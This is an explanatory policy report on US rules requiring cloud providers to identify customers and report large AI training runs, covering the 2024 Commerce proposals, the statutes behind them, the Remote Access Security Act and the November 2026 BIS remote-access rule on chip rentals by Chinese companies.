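The report has two parts. The first identifies the customer, with much the same information as the identification program collects, including the ultimate beneficial owner. The second gives the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and finish dates, main type of AI chip, and training practices. It also covers how the developer protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and any security incident in the past four years that exposed them.

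| Report | From | To | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own customer | US provider | Commerce | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider knows of it |
| Reseller's customer | Foreign reseller | US provider | 15 days after the transaction, or after the reseller knows of it |
| Reseller's report, passed on | US provider | Commerce | 30 days after the transaction |
| Answer to a request for more information | US provider | Commerce | 15 days after the request |
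| Correction | US provider | Commerce | 15 days after the provider knows of the error |

A provider knows its customer's billing details and the type of chip the customer uses. It has no obvious way, other than asking, to learn how the customer guards its model weights or whether someone stole them three years ago. i2Coalition therefore wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its model. Providers have hardly any alternative for the security questions. Relying on certification for the size of the training run is more doubtful, because the provider would then report only what the developer chose to disclose. Under the proposed definition of knowledge, a certification would also do little to protect a provider whose own bills contradicted it.

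Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations could lead to a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### One customer from sign-up to report

Suppose the proposal had become law and Commerce had set the technical condition at 10²⁵ training operations. A start-up in Nairobi wants to rent chips from a Frankfurt reseller that buys its capacity from an American cloud company. Two founders each own 40 percent of the start-up, and employees own the rest.

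On 1 March the start-up applies for 1,000 H100 chips for experiments. The reseller records its business name, place of business, country of incorporation, bank details, email address and phone number, and where it will use the service. It collects the corresponding details for the two founders, both beneficial owners. It checks the company against the Kenyan register and the founders against their passports, then opens the account. From then on it logs the IP addresses the start-up connects from.

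At this point the American cloud company has no file on the start-up, and Commerce doesn't know that the start-up exists. The company has the reseller's written identification program and will include the reseller in its next annual submission.

On 1 June the start-up signs a new contract for 5,000 chips over 90 days and tells the reseller that it will use all of them to train one model. At 40 percent utilisation, the training run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the contract is a covered transaction. The reseller has until 16 June to report to the American company, which has until 1 July to report to Commerce. Commerce would then have at least four weeks to ask questions before the run passes 10²⁵ operations, around 30 July. The run would finish at the end of August. Commerce could not stop the run under this rule unless it found grounds for a special measure.

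The reporting deadlines can conflict if the start-up instead says that the chips are for running a chatbot. The reseller sees nothing unusual except a fivefold increase in chips. Then on 20 July, during a support call, one of its engineers learns that the start-up is training a model. The reseller has until 4 August to tell the American company, but the American company's own deadline runs from the transaction on 1 June and has already passed. Commerce probably did not intend this, and a final rule would need to fix it.

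A second reseller in the chain would raise a more serious problem. The proposal's introduction describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider. If the Frankfurt company sold capacity to a reseller in Nairobi, which then sold it to the start-up, the Nairobi reseller would have no such account. The 2021 order mentions sub-lessees, so Commerce may have meant to cover such resellers, but the proposal doesn't explain who would be responsible for making them check their customers.

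The deadlines also work better for a run of this size than for one on a cluster like Colossus 1, which could pass 10²⁵ operations in about a day. Commerce might still learn of such a run in time if the 15 days started when the customer signed the contract, but not if an existing customer already had the chips and decided to start training.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. There is no sign since then of a final rule or a formal withdrawal, and the proposal imposes no duties. The evidence for this is limited. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but relies on a copy of the document from March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an independent tracker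 of federal rules, shows no final rule paired with it. It is unclear what Commerce now intends, or whether the proposal is still in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules.

Only part of the proposal is still backed by an executive order. Trump's 2021 order still requires Commerce to write customer identification rules. *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a presidential message of January 2025 printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, cites that order as part of the continuing cyber emergency. The instructions to collect AI training reports and, explicitly, to make foreign resellers verify their customers came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked that same month. A revived rule might therefore drop the training reports and return to cybersecurity, which is close to what Ramzanali recommended for other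 reasons.

The remote access rule of November 2026 has not revived the 2024 customer-identification proposal. The two have different numbers in the government's register of rulemakings (0694-AK50 for the rule and 0694-AJ35 for the proposal), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither the proposal nor the 2021 order.

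## What legal powers can the US government use to compel identification and reporting?

The president can use an executive order to direct the Commerce Department to write a rule, but the rule binds private companies only if a statute authorizes it. Presidents and agencies have relied mainly on three statutes in this field. Congress did not write any of them to make cloud companies identify their customers, and none is fully suited to that purpose.

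### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President control economic dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The order uses the emergency President Obama declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity, which lapses unless the President renews it each year.

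Under the Act, the President may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". The President may also require any person to "keep a full record" of such transactions and to report on them under oath. A foreigner who rents a server has a contract for it, and American sanctions regulations count contracts and services as property. The Act can therefore cover the rental of a server in Virginia, even though nothing leaves the country. It can authorize both the identity checks in the 2024 proposal and the special measures for barring customers.

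The legal basis is much weaker for American customers. If a company in Ohio rents servers to another company in Ohio, there is usually no foreign interest to regulate. Commerce can argue that providers have to ask Americans a few questions to identify foreign customers, and the draft rule's lighter treatment of US persons is consistent with that argument. A duty to keep full identity files on every American customer would be harder to defend, and the Act could hardly support a general duty to report American training runs.

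These powers also apply only to the threat named in the emergency declaration. The 2015 declaration is about cyberattacks, which presumably explains why the 2024 proposal would have required providers to report a foreign customer's large model only if it could help with a cyberattack. A model that could help design a biological weapon but couldn't help with hacking would have been exempt. The President could get around this limit by declaring another emergency, which doesn't require a vote in Congress.

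The Act also gives no power to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok. A foreign customer who used a rented server to publish a website could cite the same exception against a special measure that closed the account. That argument is weaker against an identity check, because the customer can still publish.

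In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, although it lets the President "regulate" imports. The decision makes it riskier for the government to derive new powers from the Act's general verbs. Record-keeping and reporting requirements are legally safer because the Act explicitly mentions them.

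### The Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a different law, the Defense Production Act, to get reports from American AI developers. The Act is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of a factory's other customers. Section 705 also lets the President obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise", and require reports and records. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, which expressly includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense.

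This power requires neither a foreign customer nor a declared emergency, so it can cover companies that customer checks miss because they train models on their own chips.

Besides the reports on large computing clusters, the order required companies developing very large models to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold partly addressed the problem of specialised models that need little computing, which Egan and Heim had left to other safeguards.

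Neither reporting duty required a cloud company to identify its customers. If a start-up trained a large enough model on rented chips, the order required the start-up to report the training and the cloud company to report its cluster. Commerce could then have compared the two reports.

#### The September 2024 reporting proposal

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the Act to compel reports. In September BIS proposed to make them a regular duty, under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. This was separate from the proposal on cloud customers that BIS had published in January. It would have applied to US companies and to anyone located in the United States who did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

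- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquire, develop or take possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The executive order set the networking condition at 100 gigabits per second, which excluded buildings full of computers that could not work together on one model.

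Companies would have notified BIS every quarter, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. In each of the seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be over the thresholds at the time.

The six-month look-ahead matters because a large run can now finish well within a quarter. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster the size of Colossus 1 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. If a developer was planning by the end of March to do a run in May, it would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If it decided on the run only in late April, the notice would not have been due until 15 July, about two months after the run ended.

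#### What remains of it

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and there is no sign that it has worked on the proposal since. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but left section 705 in place. BIS has long used that section to survey industries about their supply chains and production, and it could in principle survey AI companies without Biden's order.

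However, the Defense Production Act is temporary. In December 2025 Congress moved its expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House committee approved a longer-term overhaul by 41 votes to 0 in April, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. It is unclear whether Congress passed that bill or another extension. In October the Trump administration was still planning to use the Act's funding to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026), which is indirect evidence that the Act is still in effect. If the Act has lapsed, section 705 provides for information gathering to continue for two years, though a company could question what was left to administer.

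A company could also argue that safety test results have little to do with defense production. The government would answer that the armed forces will depend on AI, so it needs to know what American developers can build and whether their models are reliable and secure. That argument is plausible for training plans and cluster locations, but less convincing for a report meant mainly to protect the public from a commercial chatbot. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for using the Act as a general tool of economic intervention. Grabow is mainly concerned with subsidies, but an AI reporting duty depends on a similarly broad idea of national defense.

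Even if read broadly, section 705 lets BIS obtain information but not make a provider turn a customer away. Willfully refusing to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, which is a small penalty for a large AI company.

### The Export Control Reform Act and the cloud

The third statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes the President to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS administers these controls and can require a licence for any of the three, then refuse to grant it. The licence requirement indirectly obliges exporters to find out who their customers are.

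Renting out a chip fits this framework badly. Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives the use of them, which is a service and not an item. BIS developed this view in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes:

- In 2009 BIS concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter when its customer creates controlled data with that capacity and downloads it abroad.
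- In 2011 it concluded that the provider therefore needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who have access to a customer's controlled data.
- In 2014 it concluded that letting a customer use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided the customer doesn't download it.

These opinions made commercial sense, because if every use of online software had been a potential export, an ordinary software company might have had to examine each foreign login. But BIS was answering individual companies' questions about specific facts, mostly about the provider's responsibilities. Latham & Watkins point out that BIS never meant the opinions as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

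The customer may still be an exporter. If the Shenzhen company uses the Virginia chips to produce controlled technical data and sends the data home, it may need a licence even though the cloud company does not. Exporting a trained model is less likely to require one. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster explain.

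The cloud position became a serious problem for export policy only after October 2022, when BIS began restricting advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could no longer buy. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, enough to increase its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.

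### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add remote access to the activities BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

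RASA would not prohibit anything until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items, customers and uses needed a licence. The bill itself would not require providers to identify their customers, but they would need to do so to comply with those regulations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also predicts that providers will need to know who their customers are. The House bill would require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, but Commerce would not need their approval.

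The House and Senate bills share a name and define remote access very differently.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| To what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, the list of items with specific export restrictions |
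| How | Any network connection, including the internet or a "cloud computing service", which the bill does not define | A "cloud infrastructure service", meaning infrastructure as a service only |
| Risk | The Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | Also depends on a national security risk; examples include training models that help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and surveillance that undermines human rights |

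Some members of the House may not have noticed the difference. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said the bill covered access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bill printed a few pages earlier has no such list. His description fits the Senate version and closely follows its sponsors' press release, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

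The House bill also covers access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", though it leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. BIS could therefore write rules that make a provider liable to civil penalties for careless checks, even if the provider didn't know who its customer was.

#### Is the Senate definition too narrow?

IAPS thinks the Senate bill has a gap because it leaves out platform as a service, in which the provider manages the machines and supplies tools, and the customer brings its own data and code. A customer can train a model this way on the same chips it could rent directly. Under the bill, BIS could restrict the direct rental but not the platform, so a restricted company might only have to choose a different product from the same provider.

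The IAPS brief recommends extending the bill to platforms, including managed services for training, fine-tuning or running AI models, while keeping the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List. This seems sensible because the gap is easy to exploit and these services are close substitutes for the ones the bill already covers.

Congress faces a harder choice over software as a service, in which the customer only uses a finished program. The House bill's definition appears to include it, which would let BIS restrict foreigners' access to American AI models as well as the chips that train them. But the definition could also cover ordinary business software if a Secretary of Commerce found a serious enough risk, and the bill puts few other limits on that judgement. IAPS suggests that Congress could include software services if it also specified what BIS may and may not control through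 them.

#### Status in December 2026

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 July and had a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. There is no sign that it has passed since. If it does not pass both chambers before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

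### Could BIS act without new legislation?

McCormick claimed in the press release that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely to train models. In the House debate, Representative Gabe Amo said more cautiously, and more accurately, that current law does not explicitly cover remote access.

BIS already had some power to control what chips are used for. In 2025 it warned that giving access to advanced chips for AI training could require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Baker McKenzie's post on RASA. The statute supports this by letting the President control some activities of US persons, including support for foreign military intelligence services. But these controls depend on what the provider knows about the customer's purpose, and they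 don't stop an ordinary Chinese technology company from renting chips to train a commercial model.

Commerce has since used its military-intelligence controls more aggressively. The Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, and Anthropic shut down access to the models. IAPS considers it unclear whether the letter covered people who used the models online without receiving the weights, or whether existing law would allow that. Anthropic's compliance shows how much power such a letter has in practice, but no court had to decide the legal question.

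In the remote access rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the licence depend on the end use of the chip, in this case large-scale computing for restricted customers, rather than redefining cloud computing as an export. The regulated act is still a shipment or transfer of hardware, which BIS can clearly control under the 2018 Act. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

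BIS therefore did not need RASA for new chips going abroad. The chips remain under US jurisdiction even if the data center is foreign-owned. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer.

The legal basis is weaker for a data center that was already serving such customers before the rule. It may have received its chips lawfully and be using them as before, so there is no new shipment and arguably no change of use. BIS gives these operators 90 days to get a licence "or face future export restrictions". BIS could carry out this threat to cut off later supplies even if continuing the old service broke no rule. In the rule, BIS also takes positions on whether some earlier deployments were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls these positions "contestable". It would be difficult to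 penalize an operator for relying on BIS's own published opinions.

BIS could try to go further and declare that renting out a chip is an export. Agencies can change their interpretations, but since 2024 federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A company could cite BIS's position since 2009 that such rentals are not exports, as well as Congress's efforts to pass a bill giving BIS power over them. The bill's failure wouldn't help the government's case, though it wouldn't prove that BIS lacks the power, since sponsors sometimes legislate just to remove doubt.

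However, challenging BIS in court is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of its decisions from the usual law on rulemaking and judicial review. Companies are left mainly with constitutional claims and claims that BIS has exceeded its powers. Commerce used the same exemption to issue the remote access rule without first asking for comments (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

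### Data centers inside the United States

The end-use approach does not work well inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Virginia, nothing leaves the country. If the data center later rents the chips to a company in Shenzhen, that isn't an in-country transfer either, because the term covers only changes of end use or end user within a foreign country. So a US cloud company can generally rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese company without an export licence, although it would need one to send the same chips to Malaysia for the same customer.

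The rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers data centers in the United States. The summary refers to "overseas" data centers, but the license requirement is described as covering data centers "wherever located". Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and several companies may handle them before they reach the United States. If a Taiwanese supplier gave chips to a server manufacturer in Taiwan, knowing that they would be used in Virginia to serve a Chinese company, that might literally be an in-country transfer for a prohibited end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security probably did not intend this reading, since it described the rule's aim as preventing evasion through "data centers in third countries". Even if it did, the rule would not affect chips that were already in Virginia.

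Treasury sanctions bar cloud companies from serving some customers, and a company may need a licence if it knows that a customer's work supports foreign military intelligence or certain weapons. Neither restriction includes a general duty to verify every customer's identity.

RASA would close much of this gap. Both bills focus on where the foreign user is from, and the House definition requires only that the user connect from somewhere other than the chip's location. US subsidiaries of foreign companies could remain a problem, because export-control law does not normally treat a company organized under US law as a foreign person. If a Chinese group rented chips through a Delaware subsidiary, BIS might have to show that the parent was the real user, unless its regulations addressed ownership directly.

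Finishing the cloud identification rule would be no substitute for RASA here, since Commerce could use it to bar customers only over cyberattacks.

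## How do US export controls treat a foreign company that rents chips it cannot buy?

For about four years after the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could usually rent one legally, for instance from a Malaysian or Japanese company that owned a data center outside China. The controls in that period mostly covered who received the chips, not who used them. Since the remote access rule of November 2026, large rentals of this kind outside the United States have required a licence from BIS.

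### From the chip's destination to the buyer's headquarters

The 2022 controls depended mainly on where a chip was going. An exporter needed a licence to send one to Shanghai, but a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore could still order the same chip. BIS closed that route with a rule that it published in the Federal Register in October 2023. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The company's own location no longer mattered. (For brevity, a "restricted company" below is one that meets this headquarters test.)

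The 2023 licence and the remote access rule use the same test but apply to different transactions. The 2023 licence covers chips that a restricted company obtains. If a Malaysian company bought the chips, kept them and sold time on them to a Chinese company, the buyer was Malaysian, and BIS did not regard the rental as an export at the time.

In 2024 BIS extended an existing scheme to foreign data centers. Under the scheme, BIS vets a foreign company once, and American exporters can then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the purpose was "quick and reliable" supply of data center equipment, including advanced chips. Vetting let BIS ask about an operator's customers. But operators in countries where exports needed no licence, such as Malaysia at the time, had little reason to apply.

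The Biden administration then tried to control the chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers. Each country in the middle tier would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule also partly covered rentals, through a certification that the chips' computing power would not be passed on as infrastructure as a service, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies would generally have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

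BIS's decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement created doubt about the 2023 licence requirement. The rule had put the older requirement's headquarters test for the most powerful chips in the same provision as the worldwide licence, so exporters could question whether the older requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that an unknown number of chips may have reached Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries this way in the following year.

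On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 license requirement had applied throughout. BIS also told bona fide data center operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", but the guidance did not mention renting.

### The customer check in the January 2026 licence policy

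Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had become more willing to let some chips into China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP, 15,824, so it qualifies for this review. The newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

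The conditions that BIS published in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The final recipient of the chips must also run KYC checks on remote users to keep out parties such as those that US export rules already bar from receiving the chips.

This is a condition of a particular export licence and puts no duty on cloud companies in general. It is also hard to verify. The recipient will often be a Chinese company with its data center in China, so BIS would rely on it to turn away other Chinese organisations, some possibly connected to the government. An American official can ask for the customer files but may have no independent way to find out who used the machines.

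### Chinese companies' rentals abroad

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had rented access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker, which supplied servers containing them to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company that had INF Tech as a customer. None of the sales was to a Chinese company, so the 2023 headquarters test did not obviously apply.

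In December the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a company called Datasection. The cluster had about 15,000 chips, though Tencent may not have had access to all of them. Tencent could not have imported such chips into China without a licence, which BIS was very unlikely to grant.

These are individual cases, and the total computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is much harder to establish because rental contracts are private. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites reports that rentals of about 670,000 H100 equivalents added 60 percent to China's computing power. If those reports are right, China had the equivalent of around 1.1 million H100s without the rentals, and rented chips made up more than a third of the total. The estimate depends on how many foreign data centers have Chinese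 tenants and how much of each building those tenants use, and either number could be quite wrong.

The US government was apparently short of information too. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the government was trying to find out which Chinese companies were legally renting Nvidia chips overseas. The review came after Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, drew attention to the practice.

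### What the remote access rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote access rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen another BIS rule that BIS had not written.

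Following an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the rule uses "SI" wherever earlier rules used "AI". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as an H100, and the rule can apply to a company that isn't building a superintelligent system.

#### Chips and servers

The rule covers the advanced chips in export category 3A090, except separate high-bandwidth memory, and computers in category 4A090 that contain such chips. It also covers related software and technology, as well as products, such as encryption equipment, that contain an advanced chip but would otherwise belong in another category.

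Foreign manufacturers can't avoid the rule by building American chips into their own servers. Export regulations normally exempt a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value is American. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply to those servers if anyone in the supply chain knows that the chips will serve restricted companies on a significant scale.

#### Who has to know what

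An exporter needs a licence if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing to a restricted company. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal on cloud customers, so an exporter can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking questions.

Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a new cloud company in Japan. If the cloud company has announced a Chinese developer as its main tenant, the server maker needs a licence. If the cloud company has no customers yet and gives credible answers about its plans, the server maker can probably ship without one. The cloud company will then need a licence itself if it later signs up the Chinese developer.

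The access may be "direct or indirect", which includes access through resellers. A data-center operator that leases chips to a Singapore reseller cannot ignore the reseller's customers if it has reason to think they are restricted companies. The computing may also be provided "to or for" a restricted company, which could include an outside contractor training a model on the company's behalf.

Even careful checks on a customer's ownership will leave some difficult cases. The headquarters test does not appear to cover a start-up that has Chinese founders and investors but is genuinely headquartered in Singapore, though such ownership would be a reason for the data center to look more closely. If the Singapore office is just a mailing address and the managers work in Shenzhen, a data center that accepts the address without question takes a considerable risk.

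### How large is 12 million TPP?

The rule applies when restricted companies' access exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (total processing performance), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operations. The number of chips needed to reach that threshold depends on the model. Perkins Coie converted the old country quotas of 790 million TPP to about 50,000 chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip, which matches the H100. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 H100s. Nvidia's advertised 16-bit speeds for Blackwell chips, excluding the higher "sparse" figures, are 2,250 trillion operations per second for the B200 and 2,500 trillion for each chip in a GB200 server. Those speeds put the threshold at about 330 B200s or 300 GB200 chips.

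| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 (each Blackwell chip) | 40,000 | 301 |

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 chips. Four racks come to 11.5 million TPP, just under the threshold, and a fifth brings the total to 14.4 million. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were all GB200s, they would come to about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. Tencent's total would be about 540 million, 45 times the threshold, if it used all 15,000 chips in the Japanese cluster and they were B200s.

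TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not limit how long a customer can use the chips. A cluster of 759 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation performs about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days:

759 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

The 301 GB200 chips in the table would do almost exactly the same amount of computation in that time. INF Tech's cluster could do about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits in 90 days, which is above the EU's reporting threshold.

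A restricted company can still train a capable model while staying under the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s, which is under the threshold, could supply that many hours in about five months. V3 was one of the best open models of its time, but leading developers now use far more computing power. The rule would therefore hold back a company that wants to train a leading model quickly more than one willing to stay a year or two behind.

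#### Adding up customers and buildings

It is unclear whether an operator with several Chinese customers should add up their computing power when applying the threshold. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers in one place to significant computing for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies." Ten customers with 100 H100s each would have 15.8 million TPP in total, but none would be near the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to the access that a data center provides to restricted companies, which suggests using the total. A cautious operator would do so at least until BIS clarifies the point.

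Operators must also add together the chips at "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents one Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 chips and the provider needs a licence. If the sites operate independently, each is counted separately and is well under the threshold.

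This leaves an opening for customers that mainly want to run models. Training a large model works best when all the chips can exchange data quickly, but a chatbot can serve one user from Osaka and another from Sydney without connecting the two sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers and have 3,500 chips for its chatbot. Each provider might see only a customer below the threshold, and none would know the total unless the customer disclosed it.

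Crossing the threshold may affect other customers in the same building. The licence requirement covers chips "destined for use in data centers" that provide significant access to a restricted company. Read literally, this includes every advanced chip on its way to that data center, even one reserved for a German bank. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest, which would reduce this problem.

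#### Changes after delivery

A data center can cross the threshold without receiving any new chips. If a Chinese customer rents 600 of its H100s and wants another 200, the operator needs a licence before providing them, because BIS treats the change as a transfer to a new end use. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export.

Operators therefore need to keep checking customers after sign-up, tracking how many chips each restricted company can use and whether any existing customer has a new parent company. A Thai start-up renting 1,000 H100s, for example, could become a restricted customer as soon as a Chinese company buys it.

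#### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS exempts these systems because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters because recommendation is a large use of AI chips, and several of China's biggest internet companies run online shops or social networks with many users outside China.

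This exemption may be the hardest part of the rule for the provider to apply. The provider can use documents to establish where a customer has its headquarters. Whether the customer is recommending videos or training a language model depends on what the chips are doing, and the customer can switch between the two on the same chips. The provider can easily write a contract clause limiting the use, but checking compliance would require some way of observing the work.

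#### Existing rentals

Operators whose data centers were already providing significant computing to restricted companies have a 90-day period to get a licence, which ends on 17 February 2027. A pending application would not be enough. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to change it before the deadline.

The rentals to INF Tech and Tencent would fall under this deadline if they are still running at the reported size. BIS has committed only to reviewing applications case by case. That is more favourable than a presumption of denial, but operators don't yet know what would persuade BIS to approve an application.

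### The separate licence for five countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. This requirement depends on the chips' destination and has no 12 million TPP threshold, so it can apply to a small shipment for a Malaysian bank with no Chinese connection. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

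Chips for companies that have headquarters in the United States or an American ultimate parent are exempt if regular reports are filed, which Stan describes as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the reports. These show BIS where American companies are building capacity in these countries, but not who rents it from them.

The exemption does not cover the licence for serving restricted companies, so an operator has to consider the two requirements separately. Johnson describes the new restrictions as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but the licence requirement for remote access depends on where the customer is headquartered. The table shows how the requirements would apply to some new shipments, assuming the exporter knows who the customer is and the customer is not running a recommender system.

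| Data center and customer | Licence for remote access? | Five-country licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Osaka; 1,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | Yes | No |
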